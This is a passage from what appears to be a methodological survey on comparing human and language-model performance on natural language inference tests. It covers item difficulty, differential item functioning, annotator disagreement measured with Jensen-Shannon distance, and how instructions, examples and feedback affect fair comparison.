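|---|---|---|---|
| A little girl eats a sucker | A child eats candy | entailment | −2.74 |
| Two girls dance on a bridge | The girls are sisters | neutral | −1.92 |
| Nine men in tuxedos sing | Nine women in dresses sing | contradiction | 0.08 |
| People watch a tournament in a stadium | They sit outside on the grass | contradiction | 0.51 |

The two hardest pairs in the table don't require difficult reasoning. The sentences about singers contradict each other only if they describe the same event, and some stadiums have grass seating, as Lalor and colleagues point out. A high difficulty can therefore mean that people doubt the label.

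Lalor and colleagues then trained three neural networks on between 100 and about 500,000 SNLI examples and tested them on the same pairs. All three were more likely to get an item right if it was easy for people. With more training, their odds of answering correctly improved faster on easy items than on hard ones. On a second task, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, two of the three networks got worse at the hardest items as training increased. Average accuracy could hide this decline, because gains on easier items could outweigh it.

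Because human answers are expensive to collect, some researchers have tried to estimate item difficulty from language models' answers. One obstacle is that models differ too little from one another. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, the standard deviation of ability was 0.98 among people but between 0.29 and 0.58 across repeated answers from each model. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that this makes difficulty estimates unreliable, especially for easy items that nearly every simulated test-taker gets right. Even reliable estimates couldn't replace a human baseline, because the comparison is meant to test whether models and people find the same items hard.

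### Differential item functioning

A group can do worse on an item because it does worse on the whole test. To find biased items, test designers therefore compare people from different groups who have the same overall ability. If one group still does worse on an item, the item shows differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics question with complicated wording might be harder for second-language speakers than for classmates who are equally good at mathematics. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on the method, stresses that two groups' total scores can differ even when none of the items are biased.

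The same method can compare people with models. One version fits this equation to each item:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × R + β₂ × G + β₃ × R × G

R is the test-taker's score on all the other items, and G is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. If β₂ is negative and β₃ is zero, models do worse on the item than people with the same R. If β₃ isn't zero, the size of the gap depends on R.

Suppose a test has 50 items on simple negation and 50 on double negation. People get 80% of both kinds right, while models get 100% of the first kind and 60% of the second. Both groups average 80%, but an analysis that compares results on each item with results on the rest of the test would flag the simple negation items as favoring models and the double negation items as favoring people. Because the comparison is relative, it wouldn't show whether the models are unusually good at simple negation or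 unusually bad at double negation.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tried the method on a chemistry test with 22 questions and a university entrance exam with 40. They compared students with six chatbots, each of which took both tests 20 times. The equation above flagged ten questions on each test, some as favoring students and others as favoring chatbots. On one chemistry question flagged as favoring students, 92% of students answered correctly, compared with 48% of chatbot runs.

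To see how often their method raises false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. The method never flagged a question on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of the runs. On all three, strong students did hardly better than weak ones, and the researchers recommend dropping such questions before the analysis. An older method that sorts test-takers into ability bands gave many more false alarms. It also found a difference in the opposite direction for all 20 questions that the first method had flagged, which suggests that somebody swapped the labels for one of the methods.

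Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons and concluded that chatbots did relatively well on questions with tempting wrong answers based on common misconceptions, and relatively badly on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. The experts knew which group each question favored and did not look at unflagged questions, so their explanations are best treated as hypotheses. The chatbot sample was also much smaller than it looked, because all 120 runs came from six chatbots.

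In an NLI diagnostic, an item that favors models might contain a shortcut or have appeared in their training data. An item that favors people might test a kind of inference that models handle badly, or follow a labelling convention missing from the models' instructions. The analysis identifies items to inspect more closely, but it works well only if most items behave similarly for both groups. This condition may not hold even when all the test-takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same mathematics problems in English and ten other languages, and on average 48% of the problems showed differential functioning relative to English. It would therefore be risky to compare how difficult people find the items in English with a model's results on a translation.

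### Do better models make more human-like mistakes?

Larger models match human difficulty better in some studies, but the most accurate models often match it less well. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong first interpretation. All the models ranked the types of sentence by difficulty much as people did, but the larger ones also came closer to the human ranking of individual sentences, so a match on types is weak evidence of a match on the sentences within them.

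*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models on 18 analogy problems. Llama 3.1-70B was the most accurate, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini best tracked which problems people found hard. Better prompts raised every model's accuracy but lowered the correlation with people for three of the four. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested 31 models and found that the strongest differed from people on some structures because the models performed better.

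A ceiling effect is part of the explanation, as it was for morphological negation, but with the roles of people and models reversed. When a model gets nearly everything right, it makes too few mistakes to compare. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, checked whether this was the whole explanation. They gave Spain's entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in 12 set-ups that differed in prompt and reasoning effort. All 12 set-ups got 668 of the 828 questions right. The rank correlation between human and model accuracy on each item was 0.40.

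They then simulated models that had difficulty with the same questions as the candidates but were uniformly better at answering them. With the same ceiling, the simulated correlation was 0.63, and 95% of simulations fell between 0.59 and 0.66. The real correlation was clearly lower, so under the simulation's assumptions the ceiling can't explain all of the mismatch. Some of the rest may have arisen because, on two of the exams, the models had to answer picture questions without the pictures, which the candidates could see.

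The models were more human-like in their choice of wrong answers. When they made a mistake, they picked the candidates' most popular wrong option about as often as they would have if their mistakes had been distributed across the wrong options like the candidates'. NLI researchers can do a similar check by recording whether people and models that miss an entailed item label it neutral or a contradiction.

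In the most extreme cases, people miss items that a model gets right. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, collected three human judgments per puzzle, and on 43 puzzles all three were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those. The researchers inspected them, found no single reason for the difference, and concluded that the model was simply better at generating and checking possible answers. Such results are a reason not to drop every item that people fail, since some have a good answer.

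### Guesses, slips and stable errors

A single wrong answer could be a slip, a guess or a settled belief, and each has a different meaning for the comparison with a model. Slips say little about how people reason, while settled mistakes say a lot. The balanced errors on HANS made it unlikely that many people relied on the shortcuts, but they couldn't separate guesses from misreadings. Showing people the items they missed a second time can help, because the three causes lead to different results:

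| Reason for the first mistake | Missed again with two labels | Missed again with three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Slip by someone who slips 2% of the time | 2% | 2% |
| Random guess | 50% | 67% |
| Settled belief | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Studdiford and Lupyan ran such a retest in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), though their task tested reasoning about everyday cause and effect rather than NLI. People read a short scenario with a blank and chose the more likely of two ways to fill it. In one scenario, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In the main experiment, 142 people averaged 71% on 433 scenarios.

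Later in the session, people in a second group again saw the questions they had missed, and explained their answers. Missing a question the first time raised the odds of missing it the second time by a factor of 3.84 (95% interval 2.92 to 5.07). Someone who would miss 20% of the questions they had previously got right would therefore miss about 49% of those they had got wrong. So the errors were not pure guesses, but many would disappear on a second try. Studdiford and Lupyan describe the errors as "broadly consistent", which is a generous reading of these numbers.

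The evidence also has some problems. The calculation requires repeats of questions that people had got right, but Studdiford and Lupyan describe repeating only the missed ones. They give the size of the group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. Because both answers came from the same session, some people may have remembered and repeated their first choice. A retest on another day would reduce that risk.

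Studdiford and Lupyan also compared people with 46 models. Gemma-4-12b fitted the human data best but was only 61% accurate. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% but matched people less well, because they avoided common human mistakes. Across the 22 combinations of category and question format, the correlation between Gemma's results and human accuracy was 0.89, but within categories it was only moderate. Reporting only the 0.89 correlation would overstate how closely the model matches people on individual items.

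To test whether Gemma's human-like answers came from general rules or from associations with particular words, researchers switched off parts of the network. Switching off the parts that responded to irrelevant details, such as whether an object was a painting or a mountain, reduced the match with people's answers much more than switching off the parts that responded to the relation being tested. This experiment can't be done on people, so the evidence that human reasoning works this way is less direct.

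People's answers varied with details that should not matter. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people chose the gold answer, that the coffee gets colder. When the scenario mentioned stew, fewer than 1% chose the gold answer. The answers about stew would be almost perfectly stable on a retest. But people may have assumed that the stove was mentioned because it was heating the stew, which would make "warmer" a reasonable answer.

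## What if people disagree about the right answer?

In one SNLI item, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, the hypothesis is that she is listening to music, and the gold label is entailment. When Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) asked 100 people to label the item for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, only 7 chose entailment. The other 93 chose neutral, presumably because she might be listening to a podcast or to nothing at all. Those 93 people were right and the gold label was wrong, so the 7% accuracy doesn't show that the item is hard.

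### Four reasons for a low item accuracy

People can miss an item because the inference is hard, they are careless, the gold label is wrong, or they read the sentences differently from whoever wrote the label. The first two items in the table are invented.

| Reason | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Frequent other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard inference | It is not true that nobody failed to reply. | Somebody did not reply. | entailment | contradiction |
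| Careless reader | Three dogs are asleep. | Some animals are asleep. | entailment | either of the others |
| Wrong gold label | A woman is wearing headphones. | She is listening to music. | entailment | neutral |
| Different reading | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | neutral | contradiction |

In strict logic, the last item is neutral, because the doctor and the actor may have paid each other. Most ordinary readers would probably assume that both sentences describe the same payment and so contradict each other. The item comes from HANS, where the difference doesn't matter because both answers count as "not entailment". On a three-label test with neutral as the gold label, people who assume a single event lose a point on every item like this.

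Item accuracy can't separate these causes, but other evidence can. If the inference is hard, most people accept the gold label after more time or an explanation. Careless mistakes mostly disappear on a retest. If the gold label is wrong, nearly everyone agrees on a different answer. If people read the item differently, they stay split, and each side can give a sensible reason. Researchers call this last kind label variation.

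Wrong gold labels can also favor models over people. Declerck and colleagues describe a SuperGLUE item in which a passage says shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. They point out that a model can pick up accidental patterns shared by the training and test data, and so give the official answer without good evidence for it. People who see only the test item can't learn those patterns.

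### Disagreement that doesn't go away

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tests whether disagreement about NLI items is just noise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers about each pair. Workers moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

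If disagreement is noise, the ratings for a pair should form one bell curve around the true answer, though the curve may be wide for a difficult pair. If people read the pair in two ways, the ratings may have two peaks. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside 10 ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted those 10 ratings.

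For most pairs, the extra curves made no difference. When they did, they nearly always improved the prediction, so the additional peaks were not due to chance in who answered. The disagreements also persisted when people saw more or less context. But a second peak doesn't prove that both readings are defensible, because people who misunderstood the instructions in the same way would also produce one.

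Nie and colleagues kept the usual three labels but collected 100 new answers for each item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items. They chose these items because only three of the original five annotators had agreed on each, so disagreement is higher in ChaosNLI than on ordinary NLI items. In a small pilot with SNLI items on which all five had agreed, new annotators disagreed much less.

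With 100 labels per item, careless workers could easily pass for people with a different opinion. Nie and colleagues therefore screened workers using items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had agreed:

1. Workers had to get five easy items right before starting. About 40% failed.
2. They then labelled 10 to 12 training items, with corrections, and needed an accuracy of at least 75%.
3. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check. Workers who fell below 75% on these checks, or missed four in a row, could not continue.

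The remaining workers' accuracy on the check items levelled off at around 92%. So if an item has a clear answer, roughly 8 of its 100 labels may still be slips. The 7 votes for "listening to music" could all be slips, but slips can't explain an even split. One evenly split item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral.

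The new majority label differed from the old gold label on 25% of the rechecked SNLI items and 32% of the rechecked MNLI items. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the majority label on an evenly split item depends on who happens to annotate it. Even so, the changed items make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set, and Nie and colleagues did not recheck items on which four or five of the original annotators had agreed.

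The choice between old and new labels can change a model's score substantially. When Madaan and colleagues rescored Llama 3.1 70B using the ChaosNLI majority, its accuracy on the MNLI items rose from 57.7% to 67.5%. On the SNLI items it fell slightly, from 60.4% to 58.5%.

### Separating errors from different readings

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) groups the causes of disagreement into uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and the behavior of annotators. A ChaosNLI item illustrates uncertainty about meaning. The premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the hypothesis is that this is how things are and "there are no apologies about it". Forty-eight people chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. The answer depends on whether "sorry" is an apology or just a way of softening bad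 news.

Gaps in the guidelines are easier to fix. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues give the example of a woman making a clay pot, with the hypothesis that an artist is sculpting with clay. The right label depends on whether everyone who makes something out of clay counts as an artist. Annotators without a rule for loose definitions like this will each invent their own.

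*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) uses annotators' explanations to separate errors from label variation. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items and explained each label. They later judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if the people who had chosen it no longer stood by any of their explanations for it. This method catches slips and misreadings without assuming that the minority is wrong.

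*EVADE* (2025) tried a similar procedure with language models, which wrote explanations for the possible labels and then rated them. Discarding low-rated explanations generally brought the mix of labels closer to ChaosNLI's, up to a threshold of about 0.8. Stricter thresholds moved it further away. A likely reason is that a moderate filter removes mistakes, while a very strict one also removes reasonable minority readings.

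### Logic or ordinary reading?

Some disagreements are about what NLI should measure. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trace this dispute to two papers. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, argued for a more precise definition of the task, one that specifies how much world knowledge counts and separates what a sentence entails from what it merely suggests. For example, "Some delegates left" suggests that not all of them did, but doesn't entail it. Manning (2006) replied that the task should feel natural to people without training, and that models should draw the inferences people draw in practice, including those a sentence only suggests.

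The two positions have opposite consequences for scoring people against an expert's answers. Suppose 10 of 100 items are reversed passives like the one about the doctor, and a linguist has labelled them neutral. If a person and a model both get the other 90 items right, the person scores 90% by reading the passives in the ordinary way, while the model scores 100% if it has learned the linguist's convention from training examples.

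If Zaenen and colleagues are right, the linguist's labels are correct, but the person has made a mistake only if somebody explained the standard first. Otherwise the 10-point gap measures familiarity with a convention. If Manning is right, the linguist's labels are wrong when most attentive readers see a contradiction. The readers' labels are then the correct ones, so the person scores 100% and the model 90%.

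The better view depends on the test. FraCaS was meant to test what follows from the meaning of quantifiers and other constructions, so a defined standard makes sense, provided people know what it is. SNLI was built by asking untrained workers what was true of a photo, so ordinary readers should decide the right answer. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the field has clearly moved towards Manning's approach, and they adopt it themselves.

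Kalouli and colleagues object that natural annotation produces poor agreement. They divided nine graduate students into three groups of three and gave each group the same 100 pairs. Half of the pairs had a clear answer, and the researchers judged the other half controversial. The table gives each group's agreement score and average difficulty rating, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Guidelines | Agreement, clear pairs | Agreement, controversial pairs | Difficulty |
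|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 77 | 53 | 2.0 |
| SNLI's | 72 | 52 | 2.1 |
| Short label definitions only | 51 | 39 | 1.5 |

The students without guidelines found the task easiest and agreed least, so people can feel sure of an answer that others don't share. But with only three students in the group, one unusual student could change the results. Better agreement also doesn't settle the dispute with Manning, because guidelines can make people agree by telling them what to answer, and he asked what they would conclude without being told.

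Models may be closer than people to the logical standard on some sentences and closer to the ordinary one on others. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2024. The models were more cautious than people about what the text implied on 15 sentences about social situations, but less cautious on 15 short, factual sentences. However, university students judged the social sentences and Mechanical Turk workers judged the factual ones, so the reversal may be due to the difference between the two groups.

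### How disagreement limits the human score

Suppose people split 60/30/10 over the three labels on every item, and the gold label is always the majority's choice. A person drawn at random then scores 60%, while a model that always gives the majority label scores 100%. The model can gain this 40-point lead by predicting the most common answer, without being any better at inference. A majority vote of five people would score about 75%, so pooling human answers closes only part of the gap.

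*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports figures for 1,000 ChaosNLI items from each of SNLI and MNLI. These figures imply that two people drawn at random agree on about 66% of the SNLI items and 55% of the MNLI items. The agreement rates limit how well the average person can score against the majority label. If a share s of people choose the majority label on an item, two random people agree on it at least s² of the time. The average of s therefore can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate, which is 81% for SNLI and 74% for MNLI.

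Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on items sampled in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the majority label on 84.2% of the SNLI items, more than the average person could. This result alone is no reason to think the model understands the sentences better than people do. On MNLI, the best model scored 71.8%, which is within the possible range for the average person.

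The majority label is uncertain when people are closely divided. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 items from each dataset. The second group's majority matched the first's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Even someone who knew exactly how the whole population would vote could therefore expect to score only 86% to 92% on the MNLI items. The expected score is 92% if every item is equally likely to get a different majority from a new group, and 86% if all the changes come from evenly split items. A much higher score would suggest luck or contamination.

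One remedy is to drop the disputed items, as Nangia and Bowman did when they rescored using only the unanimous ones. Another is to keep all the items and compare the full distribution of answers.

### Comparing splits with Jensen-Shannon divergence

Let p be the shares of people who choose each label, q the probabilities that a model gives to the labels, and m the average of the two. Then

KL(p, m) = Σ p × ln(p / m)

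Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m)

where the sum runs over the labels, and a label with a share of zero adds nothing. Nie and colleagues use the square root of the divergence, which is called the Jensen-Shannon distance. It is 0 if the splits are identical and 0.83 if they have no label in common.

Suppose people split 60/30/10 and a model gives 50/40/10. The average is 55/35/10, and the two KL terms are 0.0060 and 0.0058. The divergence is about 0.0059 and the distance about 0.08. The table compares this with other answers a model might give.

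| Model's probabilities | Top label matches the majority? | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50/40/10 | yes | 0.08 |
| 40/50/10 | no | 0.15 |
| equal for all three | no single top label | 0.23 |
| 100/0/0 | yes | 0.40 |

The model that is certain of the majority label has perfect accuracy but the worst distance. Anyone who gives just one label would do at least as badly on distance, so it measures only how closely a model matches a group and can't be used to compare a model with an individual.

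Some papers report the Jensen-Shannon divergence and others report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, often with the same abbreviation, JSD. A distance of 0.3 is a divergence of 0.09, so mixing them up makes a model look much better or worse than it is.

Nie and colleagues used the distance to compare their two groups of 100 people with the best fine-tuned models of 2020:

| | SNLI items | MNLI items |
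|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| Closest model | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| Equal probabilities for all labels | 0.383 | 0.302 |

On MNLI, assigning equal probability to every label matched the split in people's answers at least as closely as any model did. The most accurate models weren't the closest to that split. The smaller version of BERT was the closest model on MNLI, but it had the second-lowest accuracy.

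The distance between the two groups of people is about what chance alone would produce. On an item with a true split of 60/30/10, two random groups of 100 differ by about 0.06 on average. The human split is therefore highly reproducible, even on items chosen because annotators had disagreed. With 10 people in each group, the average distance would be about 0.2, so a model's distance from a small group means little unless researchers also report the distance between two groups of that size.

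### How close are current models?

Progress since 2020 has been uneven. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) reports that adding five worked examples to the prompt moved GPT-3 further from the human split on the MNLI items, raising its JSD from 0.376 to 0.425. Madaan and colleagues got better results with the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which all came closer to the human splits than BERT had. Larger models came closer than smaller ones, but all the models were still much further from people than two groups of people are from each other.

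The most recent large comparison is by Li and colleagues, who tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model gave one label per item, and the researchers treated the 32 answers as votes. They then worked out how many people, drawn at random, would estimate the human split equally well. With m people, the average squared error is

(chance that two random people disagree) / m

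On the MNLI items that chance is 0.454 and the models' squared error was 0.197, so the 32 models predicted the split of people's answers about as well as 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 people would. On SNLI they did as well as 3.8 people. By the same measure, a second group of 100 people would count as about 50, because both groups' splits contain some sampling error.

Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.4 people on MNLI and 4.0 on SNLI. Replacing up to two of the five most accurate models with less accurate ones helped more, increasing the number of people the panel was equivalent to by 20% on MNLI and 31% on SNLI. They chose the replacements using the same items they used to measure the gain, so it may be smaller on new items.

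Kohli found similar overlap among his nine models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 51 of 1,000 MNLI items, all nine disagreed with the human majority. If their mistakes had been unrelated, this would have happened on fewer than one item. About half of the wrong labels on those 51 items were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items have that gold label. The models seem to label items as contradictions where most people don't. One would expect the opposite if they applied strict logic to items like the reversed passives.

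Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably bring models closer to the majority answer. In Kohli's study, it lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 69.2%. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models before and after they reasoned. On MNLI, accuracy fell for five of the seven, but the probabilities of six moved slightly closer to the distribution of human answers.

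To find out why, Chen and colleagues gave each model reasoning written by the others. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the model that read it accounted for 83% of the variation in distance from the human split. Reasoning therefore largely determines which label a model ranks highest, but has little effect on how the model divides the remaining probability. This study's JSD figures can't be compared with those of Nie and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues converted the models' raw scores into probabilities in an unusual way that affects the distances.

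None of these results shows whether current models can predict human disagreement. Li and colleagues asked for a single label, which can't express a prediction that a third of readers would disagree. To find out, researchers would have to ask models how 100 people would split, and compare the models' estimates with those of people asked the same question.

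## Did the people and the model take the same test?

In two studies from 2021 and 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did. The people had practised on 40 sentences at the start of each session, and they learned after every answer whether it was right. The models received no instructions or examples. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), Lampinen put a few example sentences before each test sentence, and a language model then outperformed the people.

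### Trained people and an unprepared model

The task tests grammar rather than inference. One sentence begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", and the next word has to be "interrupts" because its subject is "boy". The plural nouns on either side of "boy" make it easy to choose "interrupt" by mistake. Lakretz and colleagues varied whether each of the three nouns was singular (S) or plural (P). This example has the pattern PSP, which was the hardest for models, and even GPT-3 did no better than chance on it.

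Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters, on 512 sentences of each pattern. Each prompt had two or eight grammatical sentences, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." These sentences shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentences, and none had the PSP pattern. An answer counted as right if the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

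The table gives error rates. The column for people shows how 55 participants did on the first sentence they saw from each pattern after training.

| Pattern | People, first try | Chinchilla, no prompt | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 15% | 25% | 4% | 4% |
| SSP | 33% | 72% | 8% | 8% |
| SPS | 27% | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| SPP | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PSS | 62% | 41% | 6% | 6% |
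| PSP | 54% | 92% | 19% | 16% |
| PPS | 20% | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| PPP | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 33% | 32% | 6% | 5% |

With two examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors on every pattern than people did over the whole experiment. A model a tenth of its size also did better than people. The examples are unlikely to have taught the model to handle nesting, because it also did much better than people on PSP when given eight sentences without nesting. Lampinen's explanation is that a model trained on web text has learned to continue jokes and hurried forum posts along with careful prose, and the examples indicate which kind of text to expect.

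In Lampinen's reanalysis of the original human data, people on average made about as many errors on their first try as the model did without a prompt, even though the people had already finished their training. They also seem to have kept learning. Lampinen estimates that each further PSP sentence cut the odds of an error by about a fifth, which would bring the error rate down from 54% to about 32% by the fifth sentence. But the trend falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), and the 54% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

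The two tests still differ. People read Italian and had to report grammatical errors, while the model read English and chose between two verbs. The first-try figures cover only sentences that contained an error, so someone reluctant to report errors could miss more than half of them without guessing. These figures are therefore weak evidence that people performed at chance.

The lesson about method also applies to NLI, where similar mismatches are common. The SuperGLUE workers practised first, whereas a model that gets no examples is given only the question. Fine-tuned models such as BERT, however, had far more examples than people did.

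### Performance, competence and fair constraints

Psychologists who compare infants, adults and animals have long dealt with this problem. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their approach to AI. Performance is what somebody does on a test, and competence is the underlying knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They know that things fall, but their poor hand control hides that knowledge.

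Removing an obstacle can also support the conclusion that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison "species-fair", each with an example from computer vision:

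1. **Limit machines like humans.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a network take a cat for a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers made a network view pictures through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool it were large enough to fool people who saw the picture briefly.
2. **Limit humans like machines.** Networks label certain patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle" or a "bagel". People would never volunteer those names, but when they had to choose from the network's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
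3. **Adapt the task to each side.** People recognise an object in a small piece of a photo until the piece shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but only because researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

For NLI, the first principle might mean making a model answer immediately, and the second might mean giving people only the model's three labels. The third allows people and the model to get different wording if the same wording would not explain the task equally well to both.

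The same questions can make different demands on models and people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss letter puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. Models did worse on these than on puzzles with the normal alphabet, and some researchers took this as evidence that models can't reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did poorly unless they had a programming tool. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the screen.

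A defender of models could abuse the distinction between competence and performance by blaming every failure on some obstacle. Lampinen notes that critics have called claims about competence unfalsifiable for this reason. Researchers can test such a claim by naming the obstacle, removing it and checking whether the gap between models and people closes. Firestone describes a gap that probably would not close. Nine image networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but were at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. The two tasks had similar pictures and equally simple answers, so neither the pictures nor the answer format explains the failure.

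### Instructions

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave people and models deliberately bad instructions for NLI items. Some instructions asked for a different task. For example, one asked whether a passage and the sentence after it had many similar words. The passage said that a male rabbit is a buck and a female one is a doe, and the sentence called a female rabbit a buck. The right answer to the question is yes, but the right NLI answer is no, so the response shows which task the person or model did. Other instructions were irrelevant remarks.

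Each participant on Mechanical Turk saw one test item, then four controls. Webson and colleagues received 597 responses and excluded 93 people who finished too quickly. The table gives accuracy on the NLI task for one instruction of each type.

| Instruction | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the sentences mean the same | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
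| Remarks that Middle English lost most of its inflections | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |

People did what the first instruction asked, and so scored zero on NLI. The models often did NLI anyway, although GPT-4 responded more like people across all the misleading instructions. Given the irrelevant remark, people fell back on NLI about as often as the models did. A mistake in the instructions can therefore lower people's scores more than those of a model that has seen many NLI items. The items were easy and had only two possible answers, so people's success with irrelevant instructions doesn't mean that they could learn to distinguish neutral from contradiction on their own.

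The same instructions can also help a model less than they help a person. When Lampinen replaced his examples with a notice about a language comprehension study, like one that participants might read, Chinchilla's errors barely changed. Introducing the sentences as a famous linguist's examples helped much more, though the model still did worse than chance on PSP. Chinchilla was not specifically trained to follow instructions. Models with such training probably benefit more from them, so a test without examples should disadvantage current chat models less.

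Researchers also have to tell people and models whose standard to apply. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate seven sentences that earlier researchers had classified as grammatical or ungrammatical. People disagreed with that classification on six of them. For example, they tended to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have", which had been classified as ungrammatical. When Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate similar sentences as professional linguists would, it agreed with the classification on five of the seven. If an NLI researcher tells a model to judge strict logical entailment but asks people only whether the second sentence is true, they are taking different tests. Both need the same instructions about whether to use world knowledge and whether to count what a sentence suggests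 but doesn't entail.

### Worked examples and feedback

Examples help whichever side gets them, so the simplest way to keep the comparison fair is to give both sides the same ones. If people practise on 20 labelled pairs, the model's prompt can include those 20 pairs with their answers. Nangia and Bowman took the opposite approach and retrained BERT on fewer examples.

Lampinen advises against examples that come from the hardest category or share vocabulary with the test items, because they would bring the practice too close to the ability under test. He also recommends balancing the examples. When he shuffled his prompts at random, one had too many sentences of certain patterns, and Chinchilla made noticeably more errors with it. He suggests trying several prompts to check that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. If researchers improved the human training materials in pilot studies,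 he thinks they may have to tune the model's prompt as well, which they would need to do on separate items.

Feedback can change what people think the task is. In a pilot study by Webson and colleagues, undergraduates each answered 32 NLI items under a single instruction. One student, who was asked whether the second sentence was a paraphrase of the first, saw the correct NLI answer after each item. The student soon worked out that the second sentence only had to be true given the first and didn't have to cover all the details. Another student with the same instruction got no feedback, kept judging whether the sentences were paraphrases, and scored much lower. But feedback did not always help. Of the students asked whether the second sentence was grammatical, one worked out the real task from the answers and another was confused by them. With so few participants, the pilot can show only that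 these things can happen.

Feedback during the test is harder to match than practice, because people carry what they learn from one item to the next, while models usually see each item in a fresh prompt. Researchers can either stop giving people feedback after practice or keep all the earlier items and their correct answers in the model's prompt. The first option is simpler and makes accuracy on each item easier to interpret, because an item's difficulty will depend less on when people saw it.

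People get tired during a long session, which can lower their accuracy. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. Short sessions and a different random order for each person reduce the effect of fatigue, and comparing accuracy on early and late items shows how much of that effect remains.

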